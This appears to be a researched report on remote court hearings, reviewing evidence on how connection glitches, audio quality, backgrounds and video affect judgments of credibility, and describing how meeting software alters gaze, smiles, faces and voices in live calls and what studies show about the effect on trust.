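This result is a correlation, because nobody assigned glitches to hearings at random. Columbia Business School calls the glitches "essentially random" because all the participants used the same institutional internet, which addresses the concern that poorer prisoners had worse connections. But the transcripts include only the glitches that somebody mentioned. A long, difficult hearing leaves more time for something to go wrong, and a board member who is already impatient may be quicker to complain about the sound. Either could link glitches to refusals even if the glitches had no effect. Hearings with unmentioned glitches would also be counted as glitch-free,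 which could make the gap look smaller than it is.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Even if the hearings had split evenly between the two groups, which would give about the most precise estimate possible, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference would run from about 3 to 21 points. The experiments make it more plausible that glitches caused some prisoners to be denied parole, but their participants were not deciding whether to release anyone.

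### Microphones and backgrounds

A poor microphone can make a speaker seem less credible even when the connection never drops. Robert Walter-Terrill, Joan Danielle Ongchoco and Brian Scholl tested this with more than 5,100 people, as Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* reports. Each person heard someone apply for a job, introduce themselves to a potential romantic partner or describe a car accident, in recordings that were either clear or tinny. Some listeners transcribed what they heard so the researchers could check that they had understood it. Listeners rated the tinny voices as less hirable, datable, credible and intelligent.

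According to the abstract of their 2025 paper, reproduced in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear*, the effect also occurred with obviously computer-generated voices. This makes the effect harder to explain as a judgment about the kind of person who owns a bad microphone.

Barnstone (2025) tried to repeat part of this work and failed. In *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, he played the original job-application recordings to 248 people and analyzed responses from 217. The original experiments found that clear sound raised hiring ratings by 0.35 standard deviations for a human voice and 0.43 for a computer voice. Barnstone found a difference of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. But his confidence interval reaches about 0.4, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the original effect for a human voice. He asked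 about hiring and intelligence but not credibility.

Experiments on witnesses support the credibility finding. Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021), in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, asked 195 people to imagine they were jurors and played them recordings of two boys, one describing a trip to the movies and the other a visit to the doctor. Each listener heard one boy clearly and the other with an echo, and the researchers varied which boy's recording had the echo. The echo lowered ratings of credibility, reliability and trustworthiness by 0.32 standard deviations. In a later experiment with adult eyewitnesses, the drop was 0.55 standard deviations.

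These effects are large for something unrelated to honesty. In research on lying, the typical cue differs by only 0.10 standard deviations between lies and truths. That figure measures speakers' behavior rather than observers' ratings, but an echo seems to change how people judge a witness more than lying changes how the witness behaves.

Bild and colleagues attribute the effect to how people interpret mental effort. Listeners who find a message hard to follow tend to blame the message or the speaker instead of the equipment. In the adult experiment, participants read a trial summary, estimated the defendant's guilt, heard a witness and then estimated guilt again. They gave the testimony less weight when the sound was poor, even when the researchers held their memory of the key facts constant.

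The echo was obvious, though. In the experiment with the boys, listeners rated the clear recordings 4.07 on average for ease of understanding and the echoing ones 2.01. Software had also removed noise from the clear versions and enhanced the voice, so the experiments compare bad sound with improved sound. A slightly worse microphone may have less effect.

Warning listeners about sound quality does not seem to remove the bias it causes. In *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, Brown, McLennan and colleagues told people before they listened either that the sound quality would vary or why it varied, and the bias persisted in both experiments. *Procedural safeguards in remote criminal hearings* reports that 16 US states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts have no rules on the quality of video connections.

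The background also affects judgments, and a defendant in custody usually cannot choose it. *Evaluations of Virtual Defendants With Depleted or Rich Contextual Information* (2024) describes two experiments, with 608 participants in total, in which defendants appeared in front of a custodial, home or neutral background. Participants judged defendants less favorably against the custodial background, and also when they saw a still image instead of video. Some participants may have inferred from the custodial background that a court must have had grounds to detain the person. That would still be a problem at a trial, where detention is not evidence of guilt.

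### Bail hearings in Cook County

The best-known study of video hearings concerns bail in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. On June 1, 1999, the county began holding most felony bail hearings by closed-circuit television, with defendants in the courthouse basement. In *Efficiency and Cost*, Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010) analyzed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 using an interrupted time series, which compares the figures after a policy change with a projection of the earlier trend.

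Average bail for the affected offenses rose by 51%, or about $21,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars. Increases for six felonies analyzed separately ranged from 54% to 90%, with the largest for residential burglary. Homicide and sexual assault cases kept their live hearings, and their average bail rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for that change, calculated from the standard error, is about −5% to 31%, so a general rise in bail is unlikely to explain the whole 51% increase.

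The main confound is that the county reorganized its bail hearings when it moved them to video. The Appeal's *Video hearings the choice between efficiency and rights* describes how the chief judge set up a central court for everyone arrested in the city. Judges had previously heard these cases in branch courts around Chicago, where a public defender might handle about a dozen a day. The central court heard 100 to 150 a day, at about 30 seconds each. The public defender in the courtroom had never met the defendant and read out details that an investigator had collected at the holding pen.

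The video was also poor. It was in black and white, with so little contrast that defendants with dark skin were hard to see. Defendants who watched the judge on their monitor instead of facing the camera appeared to be avoiding eye contact.

Comparing the video cases with the live ones could isolate the effect of video only if all the other changes had affected both groups in the same way. That is a strong assumption, because the live cases made up less than 3% of felonies and involved the most serious charges. Diamond and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference, or combination of differences, raised bail. The county returned to live hearings in December 2008, within days of the researchers sharing their preliminary results with lawyers in a lawsuit over the video hearings.

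The result may not apply to other bail systems. UNC School of Government's *Impact of remote bail proceedings on bail decisions* notes that the study covered only felonies and bail amounts, not other conditions of release. *Remote Witnesses* (Martschuk, Tait and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier UK evaluation, based on limited data, that found no appreciable difference in the proportion of defendants granted bail at video and in-person hearings.

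Neither study measured credibility. A judge who spends 30 seconds on a bail hearing has little time to assess whether anyone is telling the truth. The Cook County figures are good evidence that a rushed, badly equipped video system harmed defendants, but they do not show that judges believed those defendants less.

### Deportation without more denials

*Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) compared detained people who appeared in immigration court by video with those who appeared in person. The video group was more likely to face deportation, but judges did not deny their claims at a higher rate, so the difference in outcomes does not obviously reflect a difference in how judges assessed claims.

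The difference between video and in-person cases came earlier in the process. *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice* (Bannon and Adelstein, 2020) summarizes Eagly's analysis of nearly 154,000 cases decided in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. People who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply for permission to stay or other relief, and 35% more likely to get a lawyer. Eagly suggested several reasons, based on interviews and court visits. People on video had to mail applications in advance instead of handing them to the court. They also had trouble following the hearing and talking privately to a lawyer, and many did not think a video appearance was a real day in court.

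The courts did not assign people to video at random. Eagly controlled for other factors that could affect the outcome, but the two groups may still have differed in ways that the records do not show. Comparing only those who applied for relief could also bias the results. If video discouraged people with weaker claims from applying, the remaining applicants would have had stronger cases on average, and judges should have granted a larger share of them. Equal success rates could then conceal harsher treatment. If video mostly discouraged people who were confused or had no lawyer, the bias could be in the opposite direction.

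An older study of asylum decisions found that applicants who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to win as those who appeared by video. Diamond and colleagues note that it is unclear how cases came to be heard by video, so the gap may reflect which applicants the courts assigned to video.

### Children and other witnesses by video

Experiments on child witnesses come closer to measuring credibility. In a study by Holly Orcutt and colleagues, which Bannon and Adelstein describe, children took part in a staged event with an adult actor and then testified about it in a mock trial, either in person or by one-way closed-circuit television. Mock jurors who saw the children on television rated them as less honest and less intelligent, and their testimony as less accurate. These jurors were also slightly less likely to vote to convict the man the child accused, but this difference was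 no longer statistically significant after the jurors deliberated.

In a Swedish simulation, observers who watched children live found the children's statements more convincing and remembered them better than those who watched by video. Sara Landström, a psychologist who has studied child testimony, attributes such results to vividness. A person in the same room makes a stronger impression, and people tend to find vivid testimony more credible.

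These experiments also change more than the picture. A child who testifies from another room may be calmer, and jurors may take that calm as a lack of feeling or wonder why the child is not in court. Poorer memory is a less likely explanation. Martschuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 children remembered a recent event as accurately when interviewed by video as they did face to face.

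The results for adults are mixed. In reenacted trials in the 1970s and 1980s, videotaping generally made no difference to the outcome. In *Does Convenience Come with a Price?*, 275 people rated a forensic psychologist's testimony much the same whether he appeared to be in court or on a videoconference. But they all watched a recording, so the experiment could not test the effect of having a witness in the room.

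*Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* (2023) ranks this research by study design and gives most weight to randomized studies of real decisions, of which it found only three. Two concerned medical consultations, where video made no significant difference. In the third, job applicants interviewed on video received higher ratings than those interviewed in person. In a laboratory experiment with business students, however, interviewers liked the applicants on video less and were less likely to recommend them, although they thought them equally competent. None of these situations closely resembles a trial, in which jurors mostly watch other people ask the questions.

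The experimental evidence that bad video hurts a speaker is stronger than the evidence that video itself does. Glitches and echoes usually lower ratings, while smooth video sometimes lowers them, sometimes raises them and often makes no difference. The child studies are the main exception to this pattern.

### Accuracy by video and in person

*Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* reviews the research and finds no good evidence that people detect lies less accurately by video than in person. It cites a 1998 study of child witnesses, in which observers distinguished accurate from mistaken testimony equally well by video and in person, and a 2015 study in which people judged deception better through text messages than face to face.

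The evidence is less direct than this conclusion suggests. Much of it compares video with sound alone, not with testimony in person. Bond and DePaulo provide some evidence on the effect of being in the room, since they found that people who talked with a speaker judged no more accurately than people who only watched. Observers are also only four percentage points more accurate than chance, so even a video link that removed all useful information would reduce their accuracy by only that much.

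A video link that makes speakers seem less credible can shift errors onto honest people without changing average accuracy. Bond and DePaulo's average observers correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Suppose a bad connection made them ten percentage points less likely to believe anyone. They would then correctly judge 51% of truths and 57% of lies. The average would still be 54%, so an experiment with equal numbers of lies and truths would show no loss of accuracy. But an honest witness's chance of being disbelieved would rise from 39% to 49%. If nine in ten witnesses were honest, overall accuracy would fall from about 60% to 52%.

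A poor video link can also cause mistakes by obscuring what a witness says. In another experiment by Bild and colleagues, listeners remembered fewer key facts when the sound was bad. Bannon and Adelstein describe a 2017 government report in which immigration judges at three of six courts recalled changing their view of someone's credibility after a later hearing in person. One judge had planned to refuse asylum after a video hearing with poor audio, but granted it after the second hearing, where the judge and the interpreter could hear the applicant properly and the facts became clear. Another had not noticed over video that a person had a cognitive disability. These are a few remembered cases, and judges may be less likely to recall hearings where meeting in person changed nothing. In the asylum case, a better microphone might have been enough, because the judge needed to hear the applicant's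 words.

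## How does software alter gaze, expression and voice in a live call?

A video call consists of short slices of sound and still pictures called frames, often 30 a second. A bad connection loses some of them. In AI-mediated video, software changes or replaces the speaker's appearance, expression or voice, so the call can also contain things the camera and microphone never recorded.

### From the camera to the viewer

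When a witness testifies from a laptop, the camera and microphone pass video and audio to the meeting app, which compresses them and sends them to the platform's servers. The servers forward them to the judge's computer, which decompresses and plays them. Software can alter the video or audio on the witness's laptop, on the servers or on the judge's computer.

Software on the witness's laptop can alter the video before the meeting app receives it. Microsoft's *Windows Studio Effects Overview* explains how Windows does this on computers with a neural processing unit, a chip for running AI models. Windows adds its effects to the end of the camera's own software, so apps receive the altered video as the normal camera feed. Once the witness turns on an effect, it applies by default in every app that uses the camera, even apps that weren't designed to support it. The original video never leaves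 the laptop. If the court records the hearing, an appeal judge who watches the recording will also see the altered version.

Other effects run on the platform's servers, such as Google Meet's "studio look," which repairs dim or low-quality video. For some other effects, Meet automatically uses either the speaker's computer or Google's servers, favoring the servers when the computer is weak.

A platform can also change users' faces without their knowledge, so a witness whose face was altered could truthfully deny using a filter. For *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) built a research platform that increased or reduced people's smiles during four-minute video dates. Each of the 31 participants saw their partner's altered face but not their own, and none consciously noticed the changes.

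The judge's computer can also make changes. Some video compression sends little more than the key points of a face, and the receiving computer redraws the face from them. Steele (2026) reports in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages* that, since October 2026, each participant in a Google Meet call has been able to turn on speech translation individually. Two members of a hearing panel could therefore hear the same witness in different voices, one of them generated by software.

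### Gaze correction

Gaze correction compensates for the different positions of the camera and the face on the screen. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, its Maxine Eye Contact software locates landmarks on the face and estimates which way the head is facing. It then uses this information to straighten the image and crop a strip around the eyes, 256 pixels wide and 64 high.

A neural network called an encoder then converts the strip into sets of numbers. One set represents the direction of gaze, and others represent features such as lighting, skin color, eye shape and glasses. The software changes the numbers for gaze and is designed to leave the others unchanged. A second network, the decoder, draws new eyes from the edited numbers, and the software blends them back into the frame. On NVIDIA's chips this takes less than 5 milliseconds, while a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds at 30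 frames a second.

The new eyes keep roughly the speaker's own color and shape, although NVIDIA describes eye color as a key challenge. It trained the network on about 4 million images, a quarter of them synthetic, to cover more kinds of eyes. The software invents the direction of the gaze, so the viewer can no longer tell where the speaker was looking.

Earlier systems had more trouble with detail. *FaceVR* (2016) describes a method that tracked the eyes, found an eye image that matched the desired direction and pasted it into the video. *Eye Contact Correction using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that could redraw the eyes live on an ordinary processor. The paper reports that eyelashes and glasses were hard to render in real time, and that the strength of the correction was limited to avoid "creepiness".

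Gaze correction works only within a limited range. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage*, the default settings fully correct a gaze within 20 degrees of the camera, reduce the correction between 20 and 30 degrees, and turn it off beyond that. For someone sitting 50 centimeters from an upright screen, 20 degrees is about 18 centimeters below the camera and 30 degrees is about 29. That range covers most of a laptop screen, so a witness reading notes there would seem to look at the judge. A witness reading from paper on the desk would usually be looking outside the range and would seem to look down.

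At the edge of this range, the software moves the irises gradually toward their true direction, at about the speed of a real eye movement, so that they don't jump when the correction stops. It can also preserve blinks and switch itself off when a hand covers the eyes, but in the server version developers have to enable that detection.

Constant eye contact can look like staring, so NVIDIA's eye-contact filter includes an optional setting that makes the eyes glance away at random. If a developer turns it on and keeps the other defaults, the eyes move by up to 5 degrees every 100 to 350 frames, or about every 3 to 12 seconds at 30 frames a second. An observer might take one of these glances for hesitation, although its timing is unrelated to the question or the answer.

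Microsoft offers two strengths of gaze correction. The standard one adjusts for looking down from the camera to the screen, but not for looking left or right. The stronger "teleprompter" version is for people whose eyes move around the screen as they read. It is useful for a presenter with a script, but it would also correct the gaze of a witness reading prepared answers. Effects SDK's *Eye Contact Correction (Gaze Correction)* advertises a similar product, available on request, for uses that include interviews.

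### Smile transformation

A smile filter can work by moving the features a speaker already has, without drawing new ones. Arias, Soladié and colleagues, in *Realistic Transformation of Facial and Vocal Smiles in Real-Time Audiovisual Streams*, describe a system that finds 84 landmarks on the face in each frame and moves 12 of them. Four are on the lower eyelids, two are at the corners of the mouth and six are on the lips. The researchers compared two photographs of one actor, with a neutral face and with a slight closed-mouth smile, to learn how far each point should move. The calculation for each point is essentially:

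new position = old position + strength × size × offset

The offset is the point's movement on the actor's face, rotated to match the tilt of the speaker's head. The size depends on the distance between the speaker's eyes in the picture, adjusted for head turn, so the change shrinks as the speaker moves away from the camera. The user or researcher chooses the strength, where zero leaves the face unchanged, a positive number increases the smile and a negative number reduces it. The software then stretches the pixels around the mouth and eyes to fit the new positions.

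The speaker still supplies the skin, the words and the timing of any real expressions, but the added smile comes from the actor unless someone trains the system on the speaker's own smile. The added smile also stays on, so a witness could look faintly pleased throughout the testimony, even while describing an injury. Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a smile may seem unnatural if it lasts too long or does not fit what the person is saying, but they did not test how natural the results looked.

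The system only stretches existing pixels, so it cannot reveal teeth that the lips were covering or add wrinkles around the eyes. At high settings it can turn round irises into ovals. Widening the mouth into a smile can also make it look wrong for some speech sounds, such as the vowel in the French word *tu*, which requires rounded lips. Processing each frame took an average of 61 milliseconds on the researchers' computer, fast enough for about 15 frames a second.

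People can also hear a smile, because stretching the lips changes how the mouth and throat resonate. The researchers recorded eight people making the same sounds with and without stretched lips. Stretching raised the two lowest resonances by about 5% and 4% and strengthened the higher frequencies. Their software makes similar changes to a live voice with a delay of about 75 milliseconds, and it leaves the pitch and words unaltered. Picture and sound take different amounts of time to process, so software that alters both has to keep them aligned, or the lips won't match the voice.

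### Retouching and relighting

Retouching software usually starts by finding the face and separating skin from the eyes, mouth and hair. It blurs small variations in the skin while keeping the main edges sharp, and may then lighten or color particular areas. Google Meet offers two strengths of retouching, both of which smooth the complexion, lighten the skin under the eyes and whiten the eyes (Google, 2024). Google later added 12 makeup looks that stay in place when someone touches their face or drinks coffee (Google, 2025). Zoom's version softens the focus to even out skin tone (Illinois State University, *Touch Up My Appearance Feature with Zoom*), and Zoom also has filters that add eyebrows, facial hair and lip color (Florida Atlantic University).

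These effects don't change the speaker's expression, but smoothing can remove fine lines or a flush, and heavy smoothing can make skin look waxy. Lightening the skin under the eyes hides a common sign of tiredness. When tracking fails, virtual makeup can slip out of place.

Relighting changes the light and shadow on the face. The software estimates the face's shape and position, calculates how light from another direction would fall on it, and brightens or darkens the pixels to match. Google lets Meet users set the position, brightness and color of artificial lights, while Microsoft's "portrait light" improves poor lighting and removes reflections from the screen. Some of these changes show the face as it would have looked under better lighting. Defendants with dark skin were hard to see on Cook County's black-and-white system. Relighting might have helped if the camera had recorded enough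 detail, but otherwise the software would have had to estimate what was missing.

Many products can also blur or replace the background. The software identifies the person's pixels and changes the rest, which can cut off hair, fingers or part of a chair. A replacement background could spare a defendant in custody from appearing in front of a prison wall. It could also hide someone else in the room.

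### Avatars and replaced faces

An avatar is an animated figure that replaces the speaker's image and follows the speaker's movements or voice. Zoom (2026) describes animal avatars, cartoon characters that users assemble from a gallery, and realistic or stylized avatars that the company generates from a photograph. To create one from a photograph, the user must pass an identity and liveness check, for example by blinking or moving their head. During the call, software on the user's device tracks the face and makes the avatar copy its expressions and head movements.

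When a speaker uses an avatar, the voice and tracked movements are the speaker's own, and software generates the rest of the image. If the tracking software does not measure something, such as a tear or a change in skin color, the avatar will not show it. Small expressions may disappear, and a hand in front of the camera may freeze or distort the face. Tracking delays can make the lips lag behind the voice. Cartoon avatars work even with the camera off, but their facial movements then cannot come from the speaker's actual expression.

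An avatar may also look less like the speaker than it seems to, and a viewer who sees only the avatar can't tell which details are accurate. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) used Microsoft Teams' avatar feature in experiments on trust and lie detection. One of the researchers and an assistant designed 80 avatars by hand to look like the people in the original videos.

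Face replacement draws another real person's face over the speaker's. In a typical face swap, one network extracts the speaker's expression, head angle and lighting. A second network, trained on images of the other person, draws that person's face with the same expression, and the software blends it onto the speaker's head. The speaker supplies the movement, and usually the voice, hair and body. Errors tend to show around the edge of the face, and also when the head turns sideways or a hand or microphone passes in front of the face.

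A related method, facial reenactment, uses one person's expressions to control existing video of somebody else. *FaceVR* demonstrated this in real time in 2016. The result of either method is a deepfake when it passes as a genuine recording or live image of a real person. A judge who sees a deepfake may be watching and questioning the wrong person, whereas a gaze filter creates uncertainty only about the witness's demeanor.

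### Changes to the voice

Microsoft's "voice focus" filters out background noise, while Google's "studio sound" uses AI to recreate high frequencies that Bluetooth headsets and phone lines often leave out. Studio sound could reduce the disadvantage of a tinny microphone, but the restored frequencies are a prediction of how the voice would have sounded. Sounds such as *s* and *f* depend heavily on high frequencies, so a wrong prediction could affect a word as well as the tone. Google applies studio sound automatically when noise cancellation is on, so a witness who only wanted to block background noise might not realize that software was also rebuilding part of their voice.

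Software changes the pitch of a voice by dividing the sound into short, overlapping slices, raising or lowering their frequencies and joining them again. If it shifts the voice's resonances along with the pitch, the speaker can sound like a larger or smaller person. Large changes tend to sound metallic or blurred.

Software that changes an accent or makes one person sound like another usually separates the speaker's words from the characteristics of their voice, then generates the same words with a different pronunciation or voice. The result may keep the speaker's rhythm and emphasis, but the software can remove breaths, a tremor or hoarseness. It can also misidentify a word and pronounce the wrong one clearly, which is harder to notice than a word lost in noise.

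Timing is the hardest part of a voice to alter live, because software cannot play an answer that the speaker has not begun. It can easily lengthen a pause, but it can shorten one in the middle of an answer only if it is already playing the speech with a delay, which the listener may notice after each question.

Speech translation changes almost everything about a voice at once. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes Google's system for producing a translation in the original speaker's voice with a two-second delay. The model processes a continuous stream of sound and determines when to begin speaking, a Google product director told heise online (*Google Real-Time Translator*). Google has since moved Meet to a newer model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, which cuts the delay to under two seconds, according to ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live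 Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026).

In live speech translation, the speaker supplies the meaning and the voice to be imitated, while the software generates the words, pronunciation and timing. A hesitation in the translated speech might therefore come from the witness, the network connection or the software. The speaker's lips also form words in one language while the listener hears another. Google's *Learn about Speech Translation* lists possible errors, including unintelligible words, unexpected accents and changes in the style of the voice. It also warns of grammatical and translation mistakes, which are more serious in a hearing because they can make a consistent account seem contradictory.

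Google does not offer speech translation in recordings, so an appeal judge who listened to one might hear the witness's original voice, not the translated version that persuaded the trial judge. If the witness's laptop corrects gaze, however, the recording preserves only the altered version.

### What other participants are told

By late 2026, ordinary meeting products and the computers that run them offered most of these alterations. Whether other people on the call learn about them depends on the feature.

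| Alteration | Where people can find it | Notice to other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze correction | Windows, for any app that uses the camera | None described by Microsoft |
| Retouching, makeup and relighting | Google Meet | None described by Google |
| Retouching and added facial features | Zoom | None in Zoom's list of AI notices |
| Realistic and stylized avatars | Zoom | Visible watermark |
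| Cartoon and animal avatars | Zoom | No watermark described, but the image is plainly animated |
| Speech translation | Google Meet | Badge on everyone's screen at its January 2026 launch |

Alterations are easiest to miss when they come without a notice. Eyes corrected by software can pass for real ones, but a cartoon fox in place of a witness is hard to overlook, as are Microsoft's illustrated, animated and watercolor effects.

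Translation had the strongest disclosure rules. Before the launch, Google (2026) told administrators that everyone in a meeting would see when someone turned it on, and that nobody could force another person to be translated or to listen to a translation. Speakers had to give permission before others could hear their translated voices. At that stage, a meeting could only translate between English and one other language at a time. In October, Google (2026) expanded the service to 63 languages and added automatic language detection.

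Zoom's *User Transparency and Notice* describes an icon that lights up when AI is summarizing a meeting or answering questions about it, a banner that announces transcription, and a notice when AI agents are present in a chat. It lists no similar notice for retouching. Participants can therefore be told that software is taking notes on a witness's answers but not that it is smoothing the witness's face.

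A platform may not detect an effect that the speaker's computer applied before the call. Windows lets apps check whether a camera supports Windows effects and turn them on or off, so a meeting app could switch off Microsoft's gaze correction for a hearing, but this would not remove changes made by other software. For calls in a web browser, *Intent to Prototype* (Bhaumik, 2023) proposed a way for web apps to control gaze correction built into the device or browser.

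## How much do altered gaze, expression and voice change trust?

In most experiments on eye contact in video calls, researchers filmed a speaker looking at the camera and again looking at the screen, without gaze-correction software, then compared how observers rated the two recordings. The difference roughly indicates how much a perfect gaze-correction filter could raise ratings of someone who looks at the screen. Experiments on smiles and attractiveness have relied more on software, since few people can smile by an exact amount on request.

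In most of these experiments, observers said whether they liked a speaker, would hire them or thought them competent. In few did they judge whether the speaker seemed honest. A result about hiring may therefore matter much more to a job candidate than to a witness.

### Speakers who look at the camera

The largest gaze effect comes from a Hiroshima University study, *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview* (Shinya, Yamane and colleagues, 2024). The researchers filmed 12 students giving the same prepared interview answers twice, once looking at a camera on top of the screen and once looking at their own face on the screen, so that they appeared to look down. They also made sound-only versions. They then recruited 38 full-time workers to play managers holding first-round interviews. Each worker judged all 12 students, four in each format.

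The workers were much keener to hire students who looked at the camera (*d* = 1.16, 95% CI 0.74 to 1.57). They also rated those students as more able (*d* = 1.01), more cooperative (0.97) and more decisive (0.75). One worker wrote that a candidate who does not look at the camera "does not appeal to me", judging the candidate by an effect of the webcam's position.

Students did about as well in the sound-only versions as in the versions where they looked at the camera (*d* = 0.09, with an interval of −0.24 to 0.41), and better in both than when they looked down. It seems that looking down hurt the students and looking at the camera didn't help them. If so, gaze correction would mostly remove an unfair penalty. But the students were told not to gesture or change their expressions, so the video showed little except their gaze, and a livelier face might have done better than a voice alone.

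Having the camera off can also count against someone. *Turning the Camera Off in Virtual Interactions Can Harm the Reputation* (Stavrova, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people in small Zoom groups to have their cameras on or off. Other group members saw those with cameras off as less engaged, less moral and less suited to leadership. The Hiroshima workers were judging prepared recordings, so they had less reason to blame a student for the missing picture. A witness who turns off the camera to avoid seeming shifty may be judged more harshly than those students were.

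The Hiroshima effect is probably smaller than 1.16 sounds. Judging by the confidence interval, that figure appears to be the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between workers, after averaging each worker's ratings of four students. Averaging evens out differences between students, so the effect on a single rating would be smaller. The students also recorded the camera version first, and a duller second performance could have added to the gap. Their voices are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because half of the sound-only versions came from the second recording.

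A typical student's gaze was about 21 degrees lower in the screen version than in the camera version. At a viewing distance of 50 centimeters, that is about 19 centimeters below the camera, near the bottom of a laptop screen and just past the point where NVIDIA's default settings begin to reduce their correction. Smaller angles may still matter. In *Subjective influence of camera-gaze angular offset*, groups of three people held video calls, and a 10-degree gap between camera and gaze was enough to lower their ratings of how effective a business call was. At the same viewing distance, that gap is about 9 centimeters, a normal distance between a webcam and a face on the screen. But they were rating the call, and may have trusted one another just as much.

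*Look into the camera during video meetings* (Höglund) reports a similar preference among about 4,000 people who judged screenshots of video calls. They found people who looked into the camera more positive, sympathetic and present. However, a screenshot preserves a glance that might last only a moment in a live call, and the viewers couldn't hear what the person was saying.

A speaker can appear to make eye contact without looking exactly at the lens. *Don't Look at the Camera* (2024) tested this by showing people photographs of actors looking at points above, at and below a camera and asking which ones showed eye contact. The impression was strongest when the actor looked about two degrees below the center of the lens. At normal desk distances that is roughly 2 centimeters, so a small video window directly under the camera would give a witness most of the benefit of eye contact without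 gaze-correction software.

### Experiments that found little or no effect

In *The importance of gaze control during online interviews* (2025), managers rated a speaker as more competent when the speaker looked at the camera, but their separate ratings of trustworthiness and goodwill did not change. They watched a recorded self-introduction in which the speaker, who was working with the researchers, looked either into the camera or down at the question prompt, where an interviewer's face would be in a live call.

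This is the natural-gaze experiment most relevant to courts, because it separates trust from a generally good impression. Managers may have thought the speaker was reading, which suggests poor preparation more than dishonesty. The result is also a reason not to treat the Hiroshima hiring scores as a measure of trust, since an employer may simply prefer candidates who seem competent.

In *Investigating the Effects of Simulated Eye Contact in Video Call Interviews*, Jelson, Tausif and colleagues (2025) report two studies in which simulated eye contact had little effect even on overall evaluations, despite the popular advice to look at the camera. In the first, participants interviewed a person who was secretly working with the researchers and who looked at the camera half the time, while the researchers tracked where the participants looked. In the second, people with interviewing experience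 rated recorded interviews, half of which had simulated eye contact.

A live interviewer has more to do than the Hiroshima workers had. Someone who is thinking of the next question or taking notes will miss much of what the candidate's eyes are doing. But distraction cannot explain the result of the second study, where people only had to watch.

Jang's (2025) experiment, *Eye Contact & Virtual Interview Outcomes*, was well designed to help settle the disagreement. Jang randomly assigned 194 people to watch an actor playing an applicant who looked either at a camera above the monitor or at the center of the monitor, with the same script and setting. Viewers rated the applicant's likability and intelligence, recommended a salary and said whether they would hire the applicant. With about 97 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard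 deviations. But Jang's description of the dataset doesn't report the results. The experiment also used only one actor, and people may differ in how natural they look when staring into a lens.

A steady gaze is not a sign of honesty. A large body of research finds almost no relationship between gaze and lying, and one study found that honest witnesses looked down more often than deceptive ones when answering questions (*d* = 0.79). That study, *Are you really looking at me?* (2019), used software that detects from ordinary video when one person is looking at another. If its result held generally, looking down would be a diagnostic cue for the truth, and a gaze filter would hide it. A single result that conflicts with much more research doesn't justify believing witnesses because they look down, but it is another reason not to trust them more when they don't.

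### Tests of gaze-correction software

Two experiments connected with Humboldt University of Berlin tested the gaze-correction program Casablanca.ai. Sevindik (2025), in *KI und ihre Auswirkung auf die Kommunikation*, used it in simulated job interviews and questioned participants at several points. The software seemed to strengthen the impressions people already had, making likable people come across as more likable and unlikable people as even less likable.

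If this is right, an average can hide the effect. Suppose the filter raises the ratings of half the candidates by 0.3 points and lowers the ratings of the other half by the same amount. The average change is zero, so an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect, although the filter had changed how every candidate came across. A witness whom the judge already disliked would be better off without the filter.

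The evidence for this is still weak. Sevindik says the effect seemed to become significant from about the ninth minute and calls for a larger sample. Testing at several points in time makes it more likely that one result will look significant by chance. The timing is worth testing again, though, because the Hiroshima recordings lasted only one to two minutes, too short to show an effect that takes about nine minutes to appear.

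The other test is a doctoral thesis by Antonia Müller, which the software's maker summarizes on a page called *Scientific studies*. Müller set out to examine whether the software made people seem more likable, competent and engaged. In the main study, 52 reviewers found applicants more engaged when the software corrected their gaze, and were more willing to stay in contact with them. The company's list of key results does not mention likability, competence or any measure of trust, although the same page later names trust as a benefit. Because the company sells the software, it has a reason to pick the best findings, so the engagement result is more useful than the absence of other results.

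*Even better than the real thing*, an abstract published by the research-software company iMotions, reports an experiment comparing three product presenters: a realistic digital human, a real person, and a real person whose video had been edited to give unblinking eye contact. Viewers trusted the edited presenter more than the unedited one and were willing to pay more for the product. They rarely noticed anything wrong with the video.

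The abstract attributes this to imperfection, on the theory that a slightly flawed face seems more authentic than a perfect one. A simpler explanation is that viewers liked the eye contact. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the eye contact was itself the flaw. The edit also removed blinking, which a live gaze filter may not do. A viewer deciding what to pay for a product has less reason to be wary of a confident stare than a judge hearing cross-examination.

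Older evidence suggests that real eye contact over video can support trust. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people using a video system that preserved gaze reached the same level of trust as in face-to-face meetings. Such a system lets the other person tell when the speaker looks at them and when the speaker looks away. A gaze-correction filter removes that information, so three judges on the same call may all seem to have the witness's attention at once.

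The researcher Troje raises a related objection in an article from York University, arguing that changing only the eyes cannot restore natural eye contact, which depends on how both people move. He would prefer software that tracks the viewer's head and adjusts the camera's apparent position to match, so that the picture changes as it would through a window. That would correct the geometry of the call without inventing where anyone was looking.

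### Smiles altered during a conversation

The dating experiment by Arias-Sarah and colleagues is a more realistic test, because people talked freely while a live filter changed their faces. The 31 participants had 60 video dates in total. On some dates the filter increased both people's smiles, on others it reduced both, and on the rest it increased one and reduced the other. The researchers made the changes subtle but visible. Before and after each date, participants used seven-point scales to rate their own interest, their partner's interest, the conversation and how much the partner was smiling.

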